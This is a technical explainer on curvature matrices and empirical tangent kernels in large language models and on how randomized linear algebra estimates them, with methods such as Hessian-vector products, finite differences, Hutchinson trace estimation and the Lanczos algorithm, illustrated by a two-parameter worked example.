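# Measuring curvature and tangent kernels in large language models with randomized linear algebra

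## Curvature matrices, tangent kernels and why they cannot be written down

A neural network computes its outputs using a very large number of adjustable values. Its curvature matrices describe how its error curves as those values change together, and its tangent kernel describes how much its outputs for two inputs depend on the same values. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, use both as evidence about what a network has learned. For a modern language model, the curvature matrices are too large to store on any computer, and the kernel is often impractical to compute in full. Researchers therefore estimate their properties, mostly by multiplying the matrices by random vectors. This technique comes from randomized linear algebra, the branch of numerical mathematics that trades exact answers for approximate ones that take less computation and have a controlled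 chance of error.

The network's adjustable values are its parameters, and θ is the list of all p of them. Given a stretch of text x, a language model computes a list f of V scores, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts a dataset of N examples. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the examples.

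The gradient ∇L lists the loss's p slopes, one per parameter, and training consists of many small steps against it. The Jacobian J holds the slopes of the outputs. It has NV rows, one for each output on each input, and p columns, one for each parameter. An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, Av = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a curvature matrix, an eigenvector is a mixture of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue measures how much the loss bends along that mixture. A step of length ε along it adds about ½λε² to the change in loss that the slope alone would produce.

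### Five matrices from the same derivatives

The **Hessian** H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with entries ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The chain rule splits it in two. Take one example, with loss ℓ as a function of the outputs f. Its slope in parameter i is

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ)(∂fₖ/∂θᵢ).

Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again, this time by θⱼ, produces two sums:

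Σₖₘ (∂fₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂²ℓ/∂fₖ∂fₘ)(∂fₘ/∂θⱼ) + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ)(∂²fₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ).

Averaging over the dataset gives H = G + R. The **Gauss-Newton matrix** is G = JᵀSJ/N, where S collects the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is what the Hessian would be if the network were a linear function of its parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so neither S nor G has negative eigenvalues. The residual term R weights the network's second derivatives by ∂ℓ/∂f, which for squared error is prediction minus label.

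How much R matters depends on how well the model fits the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between H and G by the size of the residuals, so the gap closes when the fit is perfect. No language model predicts text perfectly, so its residuals could at best average out, and only if its probabilities matched those of the text. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of a 168-million-parameter language model. G cannot have negative eigenvalues, so R was not zero in that model.

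The **Fisher information matrix** F is the average, over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, of a gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The gradient is that of the label's log-probability with respect to the parameters. For softmax outputs with probabilities q, averaging the same product over labels, but with gradients taken with respect to the scores, gives diag(q) − qqᵀ. This is also the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores, whatever the label, so F = G.

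Replacing the labels drawn from the model with those in the data gives the **gradient covariance**, C = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ is the loss gradient on example n. (This is the uncentred version. The centred one subtracts the outer product of the mean gradient with itself.) Much of the machine-learning literature calls C the "empirical Fisher", but Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not a sample estimate of F, because its labels do not come from the model. They are particularly concerned about studies that draw conclusions about networks by using C in place of the Hessian.

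The fifth object, the **empirical neural tangent kernel** (eNTK), is K = JJᵀ. Its rows and columns correspond to outputs rather than parameters, with one of each for every output on every input. Each entry is the inner product of two outputs' parameter gradients, and it is large when changes to the same parameters move both outputs in the same way. "Empirical" means that the gradients come from an actual network. The best-known theory of tangent kernels concerns networks whose parameters barely change during training, unlike those of language models.

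JᵀJ is p by p and JJᵀ is NV by NV, but they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose JJᵀu = λu, with u and λ both nonzero. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu). The vector Jᵀu cannot be zero, or λu would be zero too, so it is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in the other direction. For squared error, S is the identity, so G and K/N share all their nonzero eigenvalues. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) uses this to study whichever of the two is easier. With cross-entropy, the eigenvalues match exactly only after weighting the kernel by the square root of S on both sides, so the plain eNTK of a language model has a somewhat different spectrum from its Gauss-Newton matrix. For either loss, G can have at most NV nonzero eigenvalues, so on a small dataset most directions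 may look flat only because there were too few examples.

### A model with two parameters

In this example, the model is f(x) = abx, a linear network with one hidden unit and weights a = 2 and b = 1. The two data points are x = 1 with label 0 and x = 3 with label 6. The model predicts 2 and 6, so the residuals are 2 and 0. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two points.

The slopes of f are bx in the direction of a and ax in the direction of b, so the rows of J are (1, 2) and (3, 6). The only nonzero second derivative of f is the mixed one, which equals x. That puts (2·1 + 0·3)/2 = 1 in the two off-diagonal places of R and zero elsewhere. The five objects follow, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

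| Object | How it arises here | Matrix | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian H | G + R | [5 11; 11 20] | 25.8 and −0.8 |
| Gauss-Newton matrix G | JᵀJ/2 | [5 10; 10 20] | 25 and 0 |
| Fisher matrix F | labels drawn from the model | [5 10; 10 20] | 25 and 0 |
| Gradient covariance C, uncentred | the data's own labels | [2 4; 4 8] | 10 and 0 |
| eNTK K | JJᵀ | [5 15; 15 45] | 50 and 0 |

K divided by the number of examples has eigenvalues 25 and 0, as it should.

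G has a zero eigenvalue because only the product ab affects the output. Doubling a and halving b changes nothing, so the two parameters act as one. The corresponding eigenvector is (2, −1), which raises a and lowers b in proportion. H has slightly negative curvature in this direction, because a straight step along it lowers the product a little, and the best fit is at ab = 1.8, below the present 2. At 1.8 the two residuals cancel in R, so H equals G and has no negative eigenvalue, although neither point is fitted exactly.

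F and C also differ because F uses labels drawn from the model, while C uses the data's labels. Under squared error, the model treats each label as its prediction plus noise of variance one, so the drawn labels have a mean squared error of 1 at both inputs. The real labels have squared errors of 4 and 0, so the second point contributes nothing to C, although it supplies nine tenths of F. A matrix built from the data's labels leaves out whatever the model already gets right, which is a serious defect for studying what the model knows. Centring shrinks C further, to [1 2; 2 4].

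### What researchers hope to read from them

Curvature has to be judged against mechanistic interpretability's standard of evidence. A circuit is a set of model components, with their roles, that carries out an identified computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a subgraph of the model's full computation. In the textbook example, one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses that record to continue A B C A B with C. To intervene on a component, researchers replace its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) with reference values, let the rest of the computation run, and measure the change in output. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour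 when reference values replace everything outside it.

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a list of p numbers with no components or roles attached. It may still point in a direction that matters to behaviour, and experiments that change the weights provide some evidence for this. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed low-curvature weight directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, using K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the Fisher matrix. Verbatim recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Scores on logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of their former level, while arithmetic dropped to 66–74%. Their explanation is that each memorized passage bends the loss sharply in its own direction, so averaging over many inputs leaves high curvature mainly in the directions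 that many inputs share.

That is a real effect on behaviour, but it is less clear how much of it needs curvature. A baseline that cut the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, without using curvature information, brought recitation on the same passages down to 3.0%. On the smaller 1B model, though, the curvature edit was clearly better at suppressing a second set of memorized text, famous historical quotations.

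The gradient covariance measures only how strongly, and in which directions, individual examples still pull on the parameters. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that optimizers built on it work by adapting to this gradient noise rather than to curvature.

Curvature can also be used to count how many parameters the function effectively uses, which is the number of directions that are not flat. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) proposes measuring this on a "behavioral loss", the squared distance between a modified model's outputs and the original's. At the original parameters every residual is zero, so R vanishes and the Hessian is JᵀJ up to a constant. In the simplest case, half its rank equals the local learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameter directions the data determine. For the two-parameter model above,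 at its best fit, this gives one half. The rule fails when the loss is flat to second order but not at higher orders. For example, a loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but changing w still increases the loss.

Researchers hope to learn from the kernel which inputs a model handles alike. For a single output, an eigenvector of the eNTK assigns a number to each input, and Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, conjectures that the leading eigenvectors track features the model has learned. (In the two-parameter model, the leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 3), the inputs themselves.) A related kernel uses losses instead of output gradients. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, perturb a network's parameters at random while keeping the loss low, and record which examples' losses rise and fall together. In a small transformer trained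 on addition and division modulo 97, losses on the two operations were nearly uncorrelated, and the inputs fell into separate clusters. Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not know the model's internal algorithms well enough to confirm that it had them.

Such measurements might also mark stages of learning if they are repeated on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the training of a three-million-parameter language model into stages at the plateaus of its estimated learning coefficient, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Most of the stages coincided with recognizable changes, including the formation of the induction circuit described above. In a companion experiment on a regression task, ordinary Hessian statistics did not show the clear boundaries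 that the learning coefficient did, so the choice of summary matters as well as the choice of matrix.

### The storage arithmetic

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries, which take up four exabytes at four bytes each. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it has to be stored, but that is still two exabytes. Even the Hessian of the 168-million-parameter model of Meterez and colleagues would need about 113 petabytes in full, and that of a model with 120 billion parameters has 1.4 × 10²² entries. Standard methods for finding all the eigenvalues also take on the order of p³ operations for p parameters. For a billion parameters that is 10²⁷ operations, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁵ a second about 30,000 years.

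The Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher matrix and the gradient covariance are the same size. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that storing even a few columns of such a matrix becomes impractical. A single column for the billion-parameter model takes four gigabytes. Meterez and colleagues stored 1,200 vectors with one entry per parameter of a much smaller model, and these took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors.

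For the eNTK, the Jacobian is harder to store than the kernel. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the kernel has 10¹⁰ entries and takes 40 gigabytes, which a large machine can hold. Lin estimates that the Jacobian needed to compute it, for a 100-million-parameter model, has 10¹³ entries and takes 40,000 gigabytes. Language models typically have far more than 100 outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same 1,000 inputs, the kernel itself takes ten petabytes.

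Multiplying any of the p-by-p matrices by a vector gives another vector of length p, which takes up only four gigabytes for a billion parameters. Automatic differentiation, the software that already computes gradients for training, can compute this product without forming the matrix.

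## Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If they move from θ to θ + rv, for a fixed vector v and a small number r, the gradient changes by

∇L(θ + rv) − ∇L(θ) = rHv + O(r²),

where O(r²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as r². The Hessian-vector product Hv is therefore the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Software can find it by differentiating the gradient calculation exactly, or by running that calculation at two nearby points and subtracting.

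### Differentiating the gradient calculation

The exact method comes from *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993). The paper defines R{·} as the derivative of a quantity with respect to r at r = 0, when the parameters are θ + rv. Then R{θ} = v, and R obeys the usual sum, product and chain rules. Applying R to each line of the program that computes the gradient gives a second line for its derivative, and the last of these new lines computes R{∇L} = Hv.

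The two-parameter model from the previous section, f = abx with a = 2 and b = 1, illustrates the steps. Its data points are x = 1 and x = 3, with residuals e of 2 and 0. Let v = (1, 0), so Hv should be the first column of the Hessian, (5, 11).

- In the forward pass, R{f} = (vₐb + av_b)x, which is 1 at the first point and 3 at the second. The labels are constants, so R{e} = R{f}.
- The gradient's entry for a is ebx. The product rule gives R{ebx} = R{e}bx + ev_bx, which is 1 and 9, with average 5.
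- The entry for b is eax, and R{eax} = R{e}ax + evₐx. This is 2 + 2 = 4 at the first point and 18 + 0 = 18 at the second, with average 11.

Current software automates this in two main ways. Forward-over-reverse mode carries the R-quantities alongside the gradient calculation, as above. Reverse-over-reverse mode computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v, and computes the gradient of that scalar. Since v is constant and H is symmetric, ∇(∇L·v) = Hv.

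Either way, the product takes a small multiple of the time for a gradient. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplying batches of inputs by weight matrices. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) count three of these multiplications per linear layer for a gradient, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and about nine for a reverse-over-reverse product. Measured times depend on the software. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, Google's numerical library. In PyTorch, the most common library for language models, it took four to five times as long for two transformers, though the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler.

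Memory is often the tighter limit. A backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, so the software must store them. Reverse-over-reverse mode also stores the intermediate values of the backward pass, which roughly doubles this storage.

### The Gauss-Newton product

The product Gv = JᵀSJv/N takes three steps, from right to left. The first computes the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which is R{f} from the forward pass above. The second multiplies the result by S, which for softmax with cross-entropy is diag(q) − qqᵀ at each token position. For a vector u this gives q⊙u − q(qᵀu), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so each position takes on the order of V operations and no V × V matrix is formed. The third multiplies by Jᵀ, using an ordinary backward pass that starts from the vector just computed instead of the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits.

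In the example, Jv = (1, 3) and S is the identity, so the backward pass gives (1 + 9, 2 + 18)/2 = (5, 10). The true Hessian product was (5, 11). The second entries differ by 1, which is the average of evₐx, the term that contains a residual. The same two Jacobian products can also multiply a vector u by the tangent kernel K, since Ku = J(Jᵀu).

With a large vocabulary, using automatic differentiation for the second step can exhaust memory. The *Operators* page in the documentation for hessian_eigenthings, an open-source curvature library, describes a default method that uses less. The library runs the model forward at θ + εv and θ − εv, approximates Jv from the difference between the outputs, applies the formula for S directly, and finishes with one normal forward and backward pass. Peak memory is then about the same as for a training step.

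### Subtracting two gradients

The central difference approximates the Hessian product as

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

The finite-difference method uses only ordinary gradients. Stepping in both directions is more accurate than stepping in one. In the example, the one-sided difference gives 11 + 5ε for the second entry, while the central difference gives exactly 11 because the ε² terms in the two gradients cancel.

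The table extends the count by Cai and colleagues to the other two products.

| Product | Multiplications per linear layer | Peak memory | Error beyond ordinary rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian, reverse-over-reverse | about 9 | intermediate values of both passes | none |
| Gauss-Newton, with Jv from a difference of outputs | 5 | about one training step, plus a copy of the weights | from the step ε, in Jv only |
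| Central difference of gradients | 6 | about one training step, plus a few vectors of length p | from the step ε |

### Fused attention and sharded parameters

By this count, the exact product takes only 1.5 times as much computation as the central difference. The larger difference is in engineering, because two of the techniques that make large models practical are designed for differentiating only once.

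Fused attention is one obstacle to computing the exact Hessian-vector product. An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens, so n tokens produce n² scores. FlashAttention, the standard fused kernel (a single GPU program that combines several operations), computes the scores in small blocks in fast on-chip memory and recomputes them for the backward pass, so the full array never reaches main memory. It covers the forward and backward passes but not the derivative of the backward pass. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's attention function supports a second differentiation. The exact product therefore has to use a plain implementation that stores the n × n arrays. With four sequences of 8,192 tokens and twelve heads, each array takes 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the calculation needs several.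 In their test, one attention layer at this length exhausted an 80-gigabyte GPU.

They also provide a remedy. Differentiating the backward pass requires two new sums along each row of the score array, the second depending on the first, as well as sums down the columns. Computing these in the obvious order takes four sweeps over the array. But the later formulas only subtract multiples of the row sums, so the kernel can accumulate everything else first and make the subtractions at the end of each row. This takes only two sweeps, gives an exact result, and uses extra memory that grows with n instead of n². For Llama 3.2 1B with 4,096 tokens, the time for a complete second-order step fell from 653 to 247 milliseconds, and peak memory fell from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB. Longer inputs run into other limits. A step on the much smaller GPT-2 Small with 32,768 tokens took 125 GiB, mostly for values outside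 attention.

Sharding is the other obstacle to computing the exact product. When a model is too large for one GPU, systems such as PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) give each GPU a slice of the parameters, assemble each layer just before using it, and afterwards add up the gradients across GPUs and redistribute them. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that FSDP combines the gradients outside the record of operations that automatic differentiation follows, and then clears the originals. The second differentiation therefore cannot trace the gradients back to the parameters.

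HessFormer avoids the problem by keeping each layer whole and placing different layers on different GPUs. It does this with a feature of the Hugging Face model library intended for running models rather than training them. The program sends each piece of v to the GPU that holds the matching parameters. For each batch, it switches FlashAttention off, computes the gradient while keeping the record of operations, adds up the inner product with v on one GPU, and differentiates again. The result is exact, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model it gave nearly the same spectrum as a single-GPU run. But the layers run one after another, so only one GPU works at a time. Granziol's runs took about three hours each on eight GPUs.

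Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, return to FSDP and replace the second differentiation with the central difference. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Each GPU adds ε times its slice of v to its own slice of the parameters.
2. All GPUs run an ordinary gradient calculation over the data and accumulate the result.
3. Each GPU subtracts 2ε times its slice of v, which moves the parameters to θ − εv.
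4. They run the gradient calculation again, this time subtracting the result from the accumulated one.
5. Each GPU adds εv back to restore the parameters, and divides the accumulated difference by 2ε and the total weight of the batches.

No GPU has to store all of v or Hv. Computing Hv takes the time of two gradient passes plus a little vector arithmetic. Beyond the communication in those passes, the GPUs exchange only single numbers, such as the length of v. Each pass is ordinary training code, so FlashAttention works too.

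On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight GPUs, Granziol and Juarev measured 22.21 seconds per product for their method and 89.57 for HessFormer, with similar peak memory. They describe this as a fourfold speedup, but their method processed a batch of 80 sequences and HessFormer a batch of 32. If the sequences were equally long, the speedup per sequence is tenfold. Using six multiplications instead of nine accounts for a factor of only 1.5, so most of the gain presumably comes from keeping all the GPUs busy. In a separate scaling test with the same model and number of GPUs, the new method took 9.36 seconds for 64 sequences. Something besides the batch size must therefore have varied between the paper's measurements, so the exact ratio is not very informative.

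### Choosing the step

Granziol and Juarev list their method as "exact" when comparing it with approximations such as K-FAC. It does target the full Hessian, but it has an error that depends on ε. Write D_v for the derivative along v, and let v have length one. Expanding the two gradients gives

∇L(θ ± εv) = ∇L ± εHv + (ε²/2)∇(D_v²L) ± (ε³/6)∇(D_v³L) + …

Subtracting one expansion from the other cancels the even powers of ε, and dividing by 2ε leaves Hv + (ε²/6)∇(D_v³L). The second term is the truncation error, which shrinks in proportion to ε².

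Rounding error grows as the step shrinks. If the number format has relative precision u, each gradient carries an error of about u‖∇L‖. The two gradients are nearly equal, so subtraction removes most of their content but not their errors, and division by 2ε then magnifies the errors. With B for the length of ∇(D_v³L), the total error is roughly

E(ε) = Bε²/6 + u‖∇L‖/ε.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step, ε* = (3u‖∇L‖/B)^(1/3). The error there is Bε*²/2, and two thirds of it comes from rounding. Granziol and Juarev derive the same scaling without the constants. For float32, the usual 32-bit format, u is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and they suggest steps of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² with errors around 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they suggest a step of about 0.1 with errors around 10⁻². These figures apply when ‖∇L‖ and B are about equal. The errors are absolute,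 so the relative error can be large when the product is very small, as it is when v lies mostly in flat directions.

Granziol and Juarev then varied the step on Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, using a thousand examples from its training data. They fed the products to the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates eigenvalues from a chain of them. They then looked for outliers, which are large eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest.

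| Step ε | Estimated spectrum of Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | resembles that of a random matrix, no clear outliers |
| 10⁻⁴ | clear outliers |
| 10⁻³ | clear outliers, slightly broader if Lanczos vectors are in bfloat16 |
| 10⁻² | resembles that of a random matrix, no clear outliers |

The usable steps are smaller than most of those the formula suggested for float32. For the best step to be about 3 × 10⁻⁴, B would have to be roughly ten thousand times ‖∇L‖, so the default assumption was far off for this model. Pythia-1.4B also gave fairly consistent spectra with steps from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Outliers in the spectrum are a reasonable sign that a step is usable, but they do not show that their values are right. Granziol and Juarev do not report a comparison with the exact product, although one would have been feasible for a model with 160 million parameters.

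### Rounding in the weights

The error formula leaves out a problem that Pearlmutter described in 1993. Adding a tiny εv to much larger weights loses digits of v, and this is worse in large models. The following calculation is not in Granziol and Juarev's paper.

A unit vector with p entries of similar size has entries of about 1/√p, so the perturbation moves each weight by about ε/√p. Near a weight of 0.02, adjacent float32 numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart.

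| Model size | Step ε | Typical shift per weight | Shift relative to float32 spacing at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 |
| 160 million | 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.42 |
| 120 billion | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.16 |

The last row matches the step in Granziol and Juarev's run on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. For that step, the typical shift is less than half the spacing, so rounding leaves most weights of this size unchanged. The algorithm's second move, by 2εv, is twice as large. If the entries of v are normally distributed, this move shifts about one weight in nine by a full spacing.

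The method then multiplies the Hessian by a coarse version of v, whose cosine similarity with v is about two thirds. This would bias the spectrum without destroying it. For an eigenvector spread evenly over such weights, the estimated eigenvalue would be about 70% of the true one. Smaller weights have finer spacing and lose less of v, so the actual bias depends on how large the model's weights are. The same calculation for Pythia-160M at ε = 10⁻⁵ gives a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the missing outliers there are probably due more to subtracting nearly equal gradients.

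The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened in the 120-billion-parameter run. Its algorithm adds εv to the parameter slices in place. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention rescaling the perturbation or holding it at higher precision, and the algorithm's only float32 buffers are for gradients. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious artefacts of low precision, but eigenvalues that are uniformly too small would not look like an artefact. One could check without computing gradients, by subtracting one perturbed set of weights from the other and comparing the result with 2εv. Raising ε to about 3 × 10⁻³ would restore the shift per weight that worked on Pythia-160M, but would increase truncation error.

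The problem is much worse in bfloat16, where values near 0.02 are spaced about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart. hessian_eigenthings' *Numerical stability* page recommends this format for models of seven billion parameters or more, with a step of about 0.1, and gives an expected relative error of 1–5%. But the library perturbs the weights in the format they are stored in. For a unit vector spread over seven billion parameters, that step shifts each weight by about 10⁻⁶, and even the double move changes few weights larger than about 0.001. The 1–5% figure therefore accounts for rounding in the gradients but not in the weights. Keeping a float32 copy of the weights solves this only if the forward pass also uses them in float32.

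## Estimating a spectrum from random probes

Multiplying the Hessian by each of the p coordinate vectors would recover it column by column, but computing billions of products is impractical. A few dozen or a few hundred products are still informative if the vectors are random, because a random vector almost certainly overlaps a little with every eigenvector. A fixed set of vectors cannot guarantee this. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that, for any fixed set, there is a matrix whose important directions have little or no overlap with those vectors.

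### The trace

The trace of a matrix A, tr(A), is the sum of its eigenvalues and also the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of the Hessian H measures how sensitive the loss is to noise in the parameters, since adding independent noise of variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss by about ½σ² tr(H) on average.

Hutchinson's estimator draws a probe v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, computes Av, and takes the inner product with v:

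vᵀAv = Σᵢ Aᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Every vᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is the trace. Each product vᵢvⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so the second sum averages to zero. The Hessian of the two-parameter model, [5 11; 11 20], has trace 25. The probe (1, 1) gives 47 and (1, −1) gives 3, which average to 25.

Other random vectors also work if the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix, but their variances differ. Epperly and colleagues give the formulas:

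| Entries of the probe | Variance of one estimate | For the two-parameter Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | twice the sum of squared off-diagonal entries | 484 |
| Uniform on a sphere of radius √p | 2p/(p + 2) times the sum of squared deviations of the eigenvalues from their mean | 354.5 |
| Independent Gaussians | twice the sum of squared eigenvalues | 1,334 |

Averaging s independent estimates divides the variance by s, so the typical error shrinks only as 1/√s. Gaining one more correct digit therefore takes a hundred times as many matrix-vector products.

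The number of products needed depends on the spectrum. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the relative error is at most about √(2/s) times the ratio √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ. If all p eigenvalues are equal, the ratio is 1/√p, so a single probe is very accurate for a large model. If one eigenvalue accounts for nearly the whole trace, the ratio is close to 1, and reaching a relative error of 1% can take 20,000 products.

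Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, reduce this number by handling the large eigenvalues separately:

1. Multiply A by k random vectors and compute an orthonormal basis Q for the results. Multiplication stretches the directions with large eigenvalues most, so Q roughly captures them.
2. Multiply A by the vectors in Q, and compute that part of the trace, tr(QᵀAQ), exactly.
3. Draw k new probes, remove their components along Q, and use Hutchinson's estimator for the rest of the trace.

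To see why this helps, suppose Q contained the top k eigenvectors exactly and no eigenvalue is negative. The next eigenvalue is then at most tr(A)/k, because k others are at least as large. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues therefore sum to at most (tr(A)/k) · tr(A) = tr(A)²/k, and the relative error falls from order 1/√k to order 1/k. Meyer and colleagues prove that the rough basis from a single multiplication is good enough, and that no method based on matrix-vector products can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

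With the constants Epperly and colleagues derive, 1% accuracy takes at most 507 products. At 20 seconds per product, that would be about three hours, compared with nearly five days for 20,000 products. But the method has to store a basis of 201 vectors, which would take up 26 terabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters, whereas Hutchinson's estimator does not have to keep earlier vectors. The 1% guarantee also applies only to matrices without negative eigenvalues, so it covers the Gauss-Newton matrix but not the Hessian, whose positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace.

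Hutch++ fixes in advance how many products go to the basis and how many to the remainder. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) introduces a version that sets the split during the run to reach a target accuracy. Epperly, Tropp and Webber remove the split in *XTrace* (2023). Their algorithm uses each random vector in turn to probe the remainder, with a basis built from the others, and averages the resulting estimates. The bases differ by only one vector, so the algorithm derives them all from a single calculation and needs only two products per random vector.

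In a test on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from quantum physics, Epperly and colleagues found little difference between the methods when the eigenvalues decayed slowly. When they decayed quickly, Hutch++ was far better than Hutchinson's estimator, and XTrace was better still.

### One probe as a weighted spectrum

The trace says nothing about how the eigenvalues are distributed, but the same idea can recover their distribution. For a function f, let f(A) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors uᵢ as A and with eigenvalues f(λᵢ). If f is 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it, the trace of f(A) counts the eigenvalues up to the threshold. For a probe v of length one,

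vᵀf(A)v = Σᵢ (v·uᵢ)² f(λᵢ).

The probe thus defines a weighted version of the spectrum, in which λᵢ has weight (v·uᵢ)². Averaged over random probes, this weight is 1/p, the same weight the spectral density gives every eigenvalue. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature for spectrum and spectral sum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2022) uses this to show that, for every threshold, the total weight of the eigenvalues at or below it equals, on average, the fraction of eigenvalues at or below it.

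*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) goes further and predicts that each squared overlap will be about 1/p with high probability when p is large. Totals over large groups of eigenvalues do stay close to their expected values, but single overlaps do not. For a uniformly random direction, the standard deviation of one squared overlap is about 1.4 times its mean, while for the total over 1,000 eigenvalues it is only about 4.5% of the mean. One probe can therefore describe the crowded part of a large spectrum well, but the weight it gives to an isolated outlier is poor evidence of whether one eigenvalue lies there or three.

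### The Lanczos algorithm

Computing these weights directly would require the eigenvectors. The Lanczos algorithm instead summarizes the weighted spectrum with m points, using m matrix-vector products:

1. Divide the probe by its length to get q₁. Set q₀ and β₀ to zero, and start with j = 1.
2. Compute z = Aqⱼ. This is the only step that uses the matrix.
3. Compute αⱼ = qⱼᵀz. For the Hessian, this is the curvature along qⱼ.
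4. Replace z with z − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁, which removes its components along the two latest vectors.
5. Compute βⱼ, the length of z. If it is zero, stop, because further steps would add nothing new.
6. Set qⱼ₊₁ = z/βⱼ, increase j by one, and go back to step 2, until there have been m products.

The vectors q₁ to qₘ have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and form the columns of a matrix Q. The small matrix T = QᵀAQ describes how A acts within the space they span. T is tridiagonal, with the α values on its diagonal, the β values directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere.

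This pattern follows from symmetry. By construction, Aqⱼ is a combination of q₁ to qⱼ₊₁, so all entries of T more than one place below the diagonal are zero. Since A is symmetric, T is too, so the entries more than one place above the diagonal are also zero. Step 4 therefore needs to subtract only two vectors. With rounding errors this no longer holds exactly, and Meterez and colleagues subtract the components along all earlier vectors to be safe.

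T has only m rows, so its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are easy to compute. The eigenvalues are the Ritz values θₖ. Multiplying Q by the k-th eigenvector of T gives the Ritz vector yₖ, which approximates an eigenvector of A. The weight ωₖ of θₖ is the square of the first entry of T's k-th eigenvector. Since the probe v is q₁, that entry equals the overlap v·yₖ, so ωₖ has the same form as the true weights (v·uᵢ)².

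The Ritz values and weights form a Gauss quadrature rule. A quadrature rule replaces an average over a whole distribution by a weighted sum over a few points, and Gauss's choice of points makes the sum exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree. Here this means

Σₖ ωₖθₖʲ = vᵀAʲv for j = 0, 1, …, 2m − 1.

The right-hand side is the j-th moment of the weighted spectrum, the average of λʲ. The moment for j = 0 is always 1 because the weights add up to 1, so m products give 2m − 1 informative moments.

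Chen (2024) uses polynomials to prove this in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*. Each Lanczos vector is a polynomial in A applied to the probe, qⱼ₊₁ = Pⱼ(A)v, where Pⱼ has degree j. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the product of Pₘ and any lower-degree polynomial averages to zero over the weighted spectrum. The roots of Pₘ are the Ritz values.

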